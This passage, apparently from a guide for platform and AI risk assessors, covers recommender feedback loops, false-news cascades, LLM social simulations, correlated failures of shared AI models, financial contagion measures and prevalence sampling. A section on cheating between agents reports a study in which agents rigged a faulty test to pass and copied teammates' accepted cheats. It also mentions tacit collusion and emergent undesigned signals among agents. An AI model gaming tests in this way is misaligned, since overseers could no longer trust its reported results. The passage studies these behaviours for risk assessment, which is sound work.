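Both kinds of model assume that posts travel through a user's contacts, but on many platforms a recommender system chooses much of what people see. DeVerna and colleagues note that half the posts in the "For you" feed on X, formerly Twitter, come from accounts the user does not follow. The recommender also learns from what each user watches, so what users watch and what they are shown influence each other.

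A simple version has two steps, repeated every day. Take videos about extreme dieting:

1. videos watched today = k × videos shown today
2. videos shown tomorrow = B + c × videos watched today

Here k is the fraction of such videos that the user watches, B is the number the system would show regardless of the user's history, and c is the number of extra ones it shows tomorrow for each one watched today. Tomorrow's exposure is then B + (c × k × today's exposure). If c × k is below 1, exposure settles at B ÷ (1 − c × k). If it is 1 or more, exposure keeps rising until such videos fill the feed.

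Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 4, k is 0.5 and c is 1.2. Then c × k is 0.6, and exposure levels off at 10 videos a day. But watching may also increase the user's interest. If that raises k to 0.85, c × k becomes 1.02, and after about a month these videos fill a feed of 200 a day. Reducing c by a quarter, to 0.9, would make exposure level off again, at about 17. The "rabbit hole" case against TikTok stems from fears of this kind of loop.

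*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) separates the two effects that this example combines, using "filter bubble" for the system's limited selection of content and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest. It then derives conditions under which interest reaches an extreme and illustrates them with simulated users. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises this approach for treating users and items as independent of each other. Common recommenders use one person's viewing to choose content for similar people, so one user's feedback loop can affect another's feed.

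These models show only that a feed *could* concentrate on harmful material. Whether a particular feed does depends on c and k, and on whether k changes with exposure. The provider can measure c by altering the recommender for randomly chosen users, as feed experiments do. How viewing changes interest is harder to measure, because the provider sees only what people watch, which its own choice of videos has already influenced. An assessor should look especially closely at users for whom c × k is near 1, because the few whose exposure never settles may not be visible in an average over all users.

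### The dispute over false news

A model needs separate rules for harmful and harmless posts only if the two spread differently. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence. It covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 about stories that six fact-checking organisations had examined. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false-news cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories also spread through longer chains and faster, with true stories taking about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

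Accounts with many followers didn't explain why false stories spread more than true ones, since people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average. Nor did automated accounts, which sped up true and false stories about equally. With several features of the original account held constant, users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as one reason, because false stories differed more from what users had recently seen, but they don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets.

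Fact-checkers may favour unusual rumours, which would bias the sample. To test this, three students judged 13,240 other cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. But the result may not hold on every platform. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which true ones received more shares per rumour. They consider that study less conclusive because it was smaller and predated the growth of false news after 2013.

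Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, accepted that false stories had larger cascades but questioned the differences in shape. A large cascade has to be broad, deep or both, so comparing all false cascades with all true ones can't separate differences in shape from differences in size. When they compared only cascades of the same size, the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared. The differences between petitions, images, videos and news remained, which shows that the method can detect real differences in shape.

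A simple branching process would produce this result, as Juul's slides, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explain. All cascades of four people involve the same number of transmissions, whatever their shape, so a higher R makes each of them more likely by the same proportion. A higher R makes large cascades more common but does not change the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size.

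For an assessor, this means that one model with a higher R for false stories may be enough. To see how much R alone can do, suppose that it is 0.50 for true stories and 70% higher, 0.85, for false ones. The average cascades then have 2 and 6.7 shares. (Vosoughi and colleagues estimated the likelihood of a retweet, not R, so this is only an illustration.)

The dispute also affects the choice of safeguards. If false stories spread through longer chains than true ones of the same size, a platform could warn users about any story that had come through a long chain, as Ugander says in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*. Otherwise, the warning would apply just as often to true stories of that size. Juul and Ugander conclude that making false stories less infectious may be enough.

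Matching cascades by size is appropriate for comparing how stories spread, but not for estimating how much harm they do. A false claim about a cure does more harm if it reaches 100,000 people than if it reaches 1,000, even if both cascades have the same shape. The finding about size is also more reliable than the one about shape. When DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed cascades from the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, the depth and breadth of the cascades changed with the assumptions, but the number of people in each did not.

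In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2026), Liu, Rahimian and Garimella analysed 5.1 million messages that people in northern India had donated from about 6,000 groups. They estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread more broadly and deeply than other viral messages. Each group that received propaganda passed it to 3.82 others on average, compared with 3.47 for ordinary viral messages, and the chains of propaganda were 4.92 steps long, compared with 4.77.

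Those small differences imply that propaganda reached nearly twice as many groups, so size alone might again explain the difference in shape. Liu and colleagues controlled for how often people had forwarded a message, but they did not match cascades by size. They also had to infer the routes from what they assumed was 2% of all groups. When they tested the method on artificial cascades about six steps deep, it overestimated the depth by 17% to 25%, far more than the 3% difference between propaganda and ordinary viral messages. The ranking would still hold if the error affects all types of message equally, as it may, but an assessor shouldn't treat the exact figures as measurements.

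### Simulated societies

Researchers can program a population of artificial users, let them interact and record what happens, instead of solving an equation. These *agent-based models* can combine sharing, thresholds and a recommender, and an assessor can use one to test a new feature before real users see it. But a model with enough adjustable rules can fit almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that other researchers could almost never replicate older models, and that some published findings turned out to come from software bugs.

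Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the hand-written rules with language models. They give each agent a written persona and often a memory, and the model generates the agent's posts and decisions. The agents' conversations can look convincingly human, and some of their group behaviour resembles that of people. In OASIS, a simulation that reproduced a known herd effect on Reddit, agents tended to follow the first like or dislike that a comment received. They did so more strongly than people do, so an assessor who used the simulation to forecast online pile-ons might predict too many.

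Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies and found little rigorous testing. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking the researchers, paid online workers or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most reported a single run, although the same simulation can give different results each time it is run. None varied its settings enough to show which of them determined the result.

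Even studies that used real data often tested the wrong thing. A simulation should be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose, which modellers call *operational validity*. Many simulations of social media are meant to show how a change to the feed affects users, but the researchers checked whether the agents' posts resembled real posts in style, which is irrelevant unless the feed ranks posts by style. They needed to check whether the simulation matched real platforms in when users react to one another and how those reactions change what the platform shows.

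*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes the criticism further by showing how much trivial choices can affect results. In one experiment, pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Every agent received the same instruction to act strategically and maximise its payoff, either as prose or as a bulleted list. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who used only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have missed the problem.

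A second experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. The length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. Ye and colleagues point out that a simulation's sensitivity to its settings is not always a fault. Feed length is a real design choice, so its predicted effect could be tested on a platform. But a conclusion that depends on the layout of an instruction is not evidence about people, because that layout corresponds to nothing in the world.

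Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models suit either of the established uses of agent-based models. They consider language models too hard to calibrate for realistic forecasting and too opaque for simple thought experiments. Ye and colleagues are more hopeful, but they want stronger evidence for claims about policy than for exploratory work. They concede that a simulation can pass every robustness test and still be weaker evidence than a study of people. A result can be stable because all the agents share the same unrealistic habit, which is important when an assessment could lead a platform to restrict lawful speech.

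Language models can also be the actual users of a platform. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) examines an archive of posts by AI agents on MoltBook. It traces cascades by looking for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents used, and treats the earliest post as the source. Here the agents don't have to resemble humans. However, two agents that run on the same model may produce the same phrase without either reading the other's post, and the method would count this as spread.

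### When a simulation is good enough to use

A simulation could support a decision in a risk assessment if it passed these tests:

1. *It answers a stated question.* "What happens to society if we change the feed?" is too vague. "How many more under-18s will see extreme dieting videos each week?" names a quantity that someone can later check.
2. *It reproduces the behaviour that matters.* For a question about sharing, the simulated users should match real ones in R, in the spread of cascade sizes and in how quickly they respond. The real data should be data that the modellers did not use to build the simulation.
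3. *It predicts the effect of a past change.* The modellers simulate an alteration whose real effect the platform has already measured, without adjusting the simulation to fit. This is the most demanding test, because a model can reproduce ordinary behaviour and still respond wrongly when something changes.
4. *The result holds across repeated runs.* Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times. If cascades are heavy-tailed, an assessor may need many more runs to see the rare large ones.
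5. *The result survives changes that shouldn't matter.* With language models, that means rewording the personas and instructions and using models from several developers.
6. *It does better than a simpler model.* If a branching model with one measured R predicts the past change equally well, the assessor should use that, because others can check it more easily.

Few simulations are likely to pass the third test at present, because outsiders seldom have the results of a platform's own experiments. A provider does have them, so it has less excuse for relying on an untested simulation. An assessor who only wants to look for unforeseen paths to harm can use a much weaker simulation, provided they then look for evidence of each path among real users.

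## Modelling failures that spread through shared AI models and interacting agents

AI systems can fail together because they run on the same model, as when ten employers rejected the same people in the hiring example. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, can also pass failures to one another because they now read and build on each other's work. An assessor has to distinguish the two causes, because cutting the links between systems does not fix a fault in the model they share.

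### Correlated failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals each use an AI system to sort patients by urgency, and that each system fails on 5% of days. On average five systems fail per day, whether or not the hospitals share a model. Sharing affects how far a particular day can depart from that average. The variance of the share of systems that fail at once is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

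Here N is the number of organisations, p is the probability that any one of them fails, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two. If ρ is 0, the failures are unrelated, and if it is 1, either every organisation fails or none does. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which indicates how far the share typically lies from its average.

With unrelated failures, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, and days with more than ten failures are rare. With a ρ of 0.3 it is about 12.1 points, though the average is still 5%. More organisations make little difference unless the failures are unrelated:

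| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation, 100 organisations | Standard deviation, 10,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 12.1 points | 11.9 points |
| 1 | 21.8 points | 21.8 points |

To estimate ρ, an assessor needs to know how often two systems fail on the same day. Two unrelated systems that each fail on 5% of days would both fail on 0.25% of days. If ρ is 0.3, both fail on about 1.7% of days. On a day when one hospital's system fails, the chance that another's also fails is then about a third instead of 5%.

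Even a precise ρ does not tell a regulator how likely a disaster is. Perhaps the systems depend on a common component on 30% of days, chosen at random, and on those days they all work or all fail. All 100 then fail together on 1.5% of days. Or perhaps unusual patients raise and lower every system's failure rate by varying amounts. Under one common way of modelling this, at least 20 systems fail on about 9% of days, but all 100 almost never do. Both descriptions have the same average and the same ρ. Choosing between them requires knowing what the systems share, so this is a case of model uncertainty. (With unrelated failures, 20 systems would fail together about once in ten million days.)

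### How alike different AI models are

Hospitals may not avoid the problem by buying from different companies, because those companies' models can make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and a second set of 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

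These percentages measure how often the models' wrong answers match, so they are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both models fail. Matching wrong answers matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistakes.

Voting among several models is less useful for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems. Code from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

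Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured correlation in decisions instead of test answers. Seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each decision that responded correctly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models could remove only about half of a single model's variance. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no significant effect of sharing a maker, but seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, too few to rule out an effect.

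*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how to interpret all such figures. Two models may both do badly on the hardest questions, just as two independent students would in an exam. When the paper allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models in a sample are similar, their shared mistakes make the questions look hard, which hides the similarity. In one test, OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated when the sample included other companies' models. In a larger collection of mostly open models, the models clustered by developer. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same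 or very similar algorithms.

To estimate how many hospitals could fail on one day, an assessor needs the correlation between failures without adjusting for case difficulty, because patients are harmed whether the systems failed from a shared flaw or because the cases were hard. The adjustment matters when assessing whether changing suppliers would help, because it would not if every model fails on the same hard cases.

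### When sharing a model helps

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the best-known theoretical argument against monoculture, which applies even without rare disasters. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must take the next candidate on the same list. A separate ranking would give it another chance to notice someone the algorithm underrated.

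Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough for each of two firms to prefer it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof does not establish how often this happens or how large the loss is. Above some higher level of accuracy, sharing the algorithm is better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

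Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because once the top candidate has taken a job, the next employer hires the runner-up. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a model.

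This weakens the earlier conclusion that a shared model shuts 10,000 people out of work, since that example assumed each employer rejects a fixed share of applicants. The concern about carers remains, because sharing a model can still determine *who* is left without a job. If the shared model is known to rank carers near the bottom, they will be among them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing is worse for some group if every available algorithm has an extreme bias, but they note that a bias in one shared model may be easier to find and correct than the combined effect of many models.

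Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate both the harms and the benefits of employers sharing hiring models. When 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' decisions had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. They then simulated a market in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. A shared model helped the people who were hired, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose the job they liked best. It also reduced the advantage of people with time for many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job under a shared model, but about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

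The employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Sharing an AI model can also help when the model has good information and do damage when it does not. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset in which AI models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which falsely stated that the signal of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the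 experiment shows the effect of a shared source misleading every trader, not how easily ordinary rumours would mislead them.

The effects of monoculture may fade as a market adjusts. In a simulated freight market, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found extreme agreement among AI shippers on the first day. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to the shippers' choices. An assessor who measures only the first day could overstate the lasting harm.

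### Methods from finance

The General Court rejected the financial meaning of "systemic risk" for the DSA, but methods from finance can still help an assessor trace how one organisation's failure affects others.

*Clearing models* calculate who can pay whom after a shock. In the best-known version, which Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001, each bank pays what it owes or, if it has less than that after others have paid it, everything it has. In an invented example, bank A owes B €100 million but has only €60 million. B has €20 million of its own and owes C €90 million. A pays B €60 million, so B has €80 million and falls €10 million short. If C has €10 million in cash and owes others €70 million, it can still pay in full, and the failures stop at B.

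A bank can damage its lenders before it defaults, but clearing models leave out this earlier damage. *DebtRank*, a method that Stefano Battiston and colleagues published in 2012, includes it by tracking losses of capital. If bank A has lost half its capital and bank B's loan to A equals 40% of B's capital, B loses 20% of its capital. B then passes on distress to its own lenders in the same way. Each bank does this only once, so losses don't circulate endlessly.

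An assessor could replace loans with dependence on a supplier, such as the share of a hospital's decisions that rely on one company's agent. The comparison is imperfect because a bank that is owed 100 and receives 60 knows that money is missing, but a hospital may not notice that a forecast is wrong, and may act on it and pass the error on.

Other measures infer links from market prices. They start from *value at risk*, the loss a bank should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. *CoVaR* is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress. *Marginal expected shortfall* estimates the bank's average loss when the system is doing badly. *SRISK* combines this average loss with the bank's size and debts to estimate how much capital it would lack in a crisis. These measures are attractive because they need only public data and no map of who lent to whom.

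### How well these measures worked

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016), in *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, tested 19 measures of systemic risk against several decades of US and European data. They checked whether high readings preceded unusually bad economic news, such as a sharp fall in industrial production. Only a few measures did well on their own, according to their 2015 working paper, and the volatility of financial companies' shares was among the most reliable. Indexes that combined many measures predicted bad outcomes better. The results probably understate how informative the measures were, because central banks respond to signs of trouble and may prevent some downturns.

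Predicting financial trouble is easier than identifying which bank is dangerous. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, applied six common forecasting methods to the shares of American financial companies from 1970 to 2012. For each company and day, they divided the highest forecast of value at risk by the lowest. The ratio averaged 2.26, but it peaked at 7.62 for the typical company and 71.43 in the most extreme case. The forecasts usually differed little in calm periods but diverged sharply in crises, when regulators most needed them. Measures such as CoVaR have the same problem because they are built on value at risk.

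The same four economists later tested two leading systemic risk models and concluded that estimation error alone prevents anyone from reliably identifying the most dangerous banks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (2016).

Danielsson and colleagues suspect two causes, and both apply to AI. The first is that crises are so rare that the data contain few or none to learn from. The second is that the models treat a crisis as coming from outside the market, although market participants create it by reacting to one another. If several AI forecasts agree during an uneventful year, an assessor should therefore not take this as evidence that they would agree in an emergency.

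AI assessors also have much less data than financial regulators. They generally lack:

- a register of which organisations use which model, in which version and for which decisions;
- dated failure records from many organisations, which they would need to estimate ρ;
- figures for how quickly each organisation could switch to another model or to human staff;
- anything like a daily share price that would reveal growing trouble.

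Even in finance, Giglio and colleagues had to leave out measures based on loans between banks because the records did not go back far enough. For AI, a list of the organisations that depend on each model would be a more useful first step than a single risk index. An assessor could use it to see where failures might coincide without knowing how likely those failures are.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

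Agents can produce problems as a group that no test of a single agent would reveal. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. They illustrate it with five patterns, four in an electricity grid and one in social welfare:

- *herding*, in which trading agents move together and make prices volatile;
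- *tacit collusion*, in which agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement;
- *chaotic markets*, which result from the interaction of different kinds of agent;
- *emergent communication*, in which agents develop signals that nobody designed;
- *implicit social scoring*, in which agents' shared norms amount to an unplanned rating of people.

These scenarios help an assessor list paths to harm but provide no evidence of how likely each one is. Herding has some experimental support. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes identical agents that crowded onto the same option and left capacity unused. The average loss was what one would expect if each agent chose separately but with the same strong preference, so herding does not require agents to influence one another and can be another case of correlated failure.

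*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of contagion itself. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to use tricks and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each design in advance.

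When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated. One example was usually enough, so the spread resembles a branching model more than a threshold model. Marking cheats as rejected helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

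Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

That last comparison does not prove contagion by itself, because neighbours in a network worked on the same problem, and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, even though they had no cheat to copy. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence. For example, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record had one extra line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

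Several results limit how far an assessor can generalise:

- About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.
- The instructions mattered a great deal. When they explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 44% of agents cheated without seeing anyone else's work.
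- When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.
- Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results do not show how often one would arise in ordinary use.

A provider that tests its model only in isolation could still miss the problem. It could repeat some tests while letting the model see other agents' work, and report how often the model cheats in each case. To estimate risk from the difference, the provider would also need to know how often agents in real use see each other's work and what damage a successful cheat would do.

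### Agents that serve different people

Groups of agents can also fail without copying anyone's bad behaviour. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that acted for different users but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared two arrangements, one in which each user had their own agent and one in which a single coordinator served everyone. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario and arrangement.

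In the computing setting, researchers' agents competed for a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. A coordinator achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

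More communication did not always help. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still share information through patients' notes. When agents arranged group meals and trips, someone almost always messaged the agent placing the order about the key request, but that agent had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time when it placed the order. Among Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, 73% succeeded under a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without the rule.

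In the clinic setting, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore do not have to perform worse, but the remedy that worked in one setting did not necessarily work in another. For instance, giving one agent sole control of checkout barely improved the group orders.

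The coordinator sees every user's request and has no single user to favour, so comparing it with separate agents cannot distinguish the harm caused by having many agents from the harm caused by divided information or competing goals. The scenarios deliberately made resources scarce, so their failure rates cannot be used as estimates for real booking systems. Outside an experiment, people who use the same clinic or restaurant choose their own agents, so there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a coordinator.

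## Measuring how much harmful material people encounter

Assessors have to measure how much harmful material a platform carries to begin with and who sees it, because models of how posts spread cannot show either. The usual measure is *prevalence*, the share of all posts, views or interactions that are of the harmful kind. Prevalence describes people's contact with the material, and other methods are needed to establish the damage that follows. One platform can have several very different but correct prevalence figures in the same week.

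### Posts, views or users

In an invented example, a platform hosts 100 million videos, of which 100,000 promote extreme dieting. Users view videos 10 billion times in a week, and 50 million of those views are of the dieting videos. Their prevalence is 0.1% measured by videos and 0.5% measured by views. Views are usually the better measure, because a video that nobody watches does little harm. Child sexual abuse material is an exception, because every copy matters however few people see it.

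A share of views still doesn't show who is watching. Fifty million views are an average of five per user, which sounds mild. But the same average can arise if chance alone decides who sees the videos, or if 1% of users receive 90% of the views and the rest fall at random on everyone else:

| In one week | Views spread at random | Views concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting videos as a share of views | 0.5% | 0.5% |
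| Average per user | 5 | 5 |
| Users who see at least one | About 99% | About 40% |
| Users who see more than 100 | None | 1%, or 100,000 people |

In the concentrated case, each of the 100,000 people sees 450 dieting videos a week, nearly half of what an average user watches. Real exposure can be this uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of the registered voters in their sample accounted for 80% of exposures to fake-news sources.

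An assessor should therefore report how many users fall into each band of exposure, and over what period. In the concentrated case, the share of users who have seen at least one dieting video grows from 40% after one week to 87% after four, even though the platform has not changed.

Companies sometimes publish a count without a denominator. In its 2026 risk assessment, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic content on the platform. The count also doesn't give a prevalence without the total number of videos posted. The labelled videos would be 7.6% of the total if users posted a billion videos in that time, but 0.8% if they posted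 ten billion. A higher count next year could mean more AI videos or better detection. Many AI-generated videos are also harmless, so the count doesn't measure how much harmful material there is.

A count alone can still be enough for some purposes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that generated billions of impressions in the EU. Those figures are enough to establish that Meta needed to study the risk, but not to determine whether a new safeguard had reduced the share of scams among the advertisements people see.

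### Drawing and labelling a sample

Nobody can review 10 billion views, so assessors label a random sample. Its size depends on how rare the material is and how precise the answer has to be:

sample size = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the prevalence, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for the usual 95% confidence level. Estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 views. Such a sample contains only about 96 harmful views, and chance can easily move that number up or down by 19. A prevalence of 1% needs about 9,500 views for the same relative precision, and a prevalence of 10% needs fewer than 900. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each view, 96,000 views take 800 hours.

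A *classifier*, software that sorts posts into categories, can reduce this work. Reviewers label a larger share of the views it flags than of the rest, then weight the results so that flagged views count only for their true share of all views. If the classifier flags 1% of views, and those include 80% of the harmful ones, about 27,000 labels would give roughly the same precision. But the estimate of what the classifier missed would be based on four or five harmful views, so one labelling mistake would change that estimate by about a fifth.

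The timing of a sample also affects what it measures. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples drawn before publication from samples drawn after moderation. The first kind shows what people try to post, including new kinds of abuse, while the second shows what users can see, and so what the moderators missed. Outside researchers can usually get only the second kind. They also tend to select posts by hashtag or take whatever a platform's data interface returns, and either choice can leave out parts of a conversation without anyone noticing.

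EU rules for DSA audits require auditors to justify their sample sizes and sampling methods, and to try to minimise *detection risk*, the chance that they miss a breach. Sekwenz and colleagues argue that no single sampling method suits every risk. They propose spot checks in which samples are designed for each risk and reviewers analyse the content in legal terms. Legal analysis has a clear advantage over relying on a platform's own labels, because a post can comply with the platform's terms of use and still break the law, or the reverse.

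However, legal analysis is slow, and a spot check of 500 posts provides little information about rare material. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none. Spot checks work better for examining how well moderators handled user-reported posts, because violations are common among them.

Reviewers also disagree, and the usual way of reporting agreement can hide it. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 posts out of 1,000 as hate speech, but have only 5 of those posts in common. They agree on 99% of all posts, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them marked. Assessors should also report agreement on the marked posts, because the prevalence estimate depends on them.

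### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A company may prefer to let a classifier label every view. This removes the error that comes from sampling but adds the classifier's own mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful views that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless views that it correctly leaves alone. The measured prevalence mixes correct flags with false alarms:

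measured = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (measured + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 2% of views. If its specificity is 99%, the true prevalence is 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or 1.27%. If its specificity is 98.5%, the true prevalence is 0.005 ÷ 0.785, or 0.64%. Lowering the specificity by half a percentage point cuts the estimate by about half because so many views are harmless. In 100,000 views, a classifier with 98.5% specificity produces about 1,490 false alarms and 510 correct flags.

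At a specificity of 98%, false alarms would account for every flag and the corrected prevalence would be zero. At any lower specificity, the estimate would be negative, a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong.

Companies therefore need to know specificity precisely. If they test the classifier on 1,000 harmless views and it wrongly flags 10, the estimated specificity is 99%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 98.2% and 99.5%. The corrected prevalence then ranges from about 0.2% to 1.8%. Narrowing the uncertainty in specificity to ±0.1 percentage points would require testing about 38,000 harmless views.

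Even a careful test of a classifier can go out of date. During an election campaign, for instance, many people quote hateful remarks to condemn them, and the classifier may flag the quotations. Its specificity then falls, and measured prevalence rises even if the amount of hate speech has stayed the same. Updating the classifier can also raise or lower measured prevalence. Assessors tracking a trend should repeat the human check in each period and each major language.

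### Companies' own figures

Platforms have the best data on what people see, because they record every view. Since 2021, YouTube has published a "violative view rate", based on a sample of views that its reviewers check. For the last quarter of 2020, YouTube put the rate at 0.16–0.18%, or 16 to 18 views per 10,000. The rate has a clear denominator and covers the whole service. But "violative" means against YouTube's own rules, so the rate would fall if YouTube permitted a category of video it now bans.

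Figures on moderation are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. The DSA requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, covering March to October 2024. The platforms' reported enforcement did not change significantly around the European Parliament elections in June.

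That could mean the platforms made no special effort, although some had described election measures in their risk assessments. Tessa and colleagues also consider that the database's structure may have hidden real changes. In either case, the reports do not show how many harmful posts remained. A 20% rise in removals could mean that a platform has become less safe because there are more harmful posts, or safer because moderators are catching a larger share of them.

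### Test accounts and donated data

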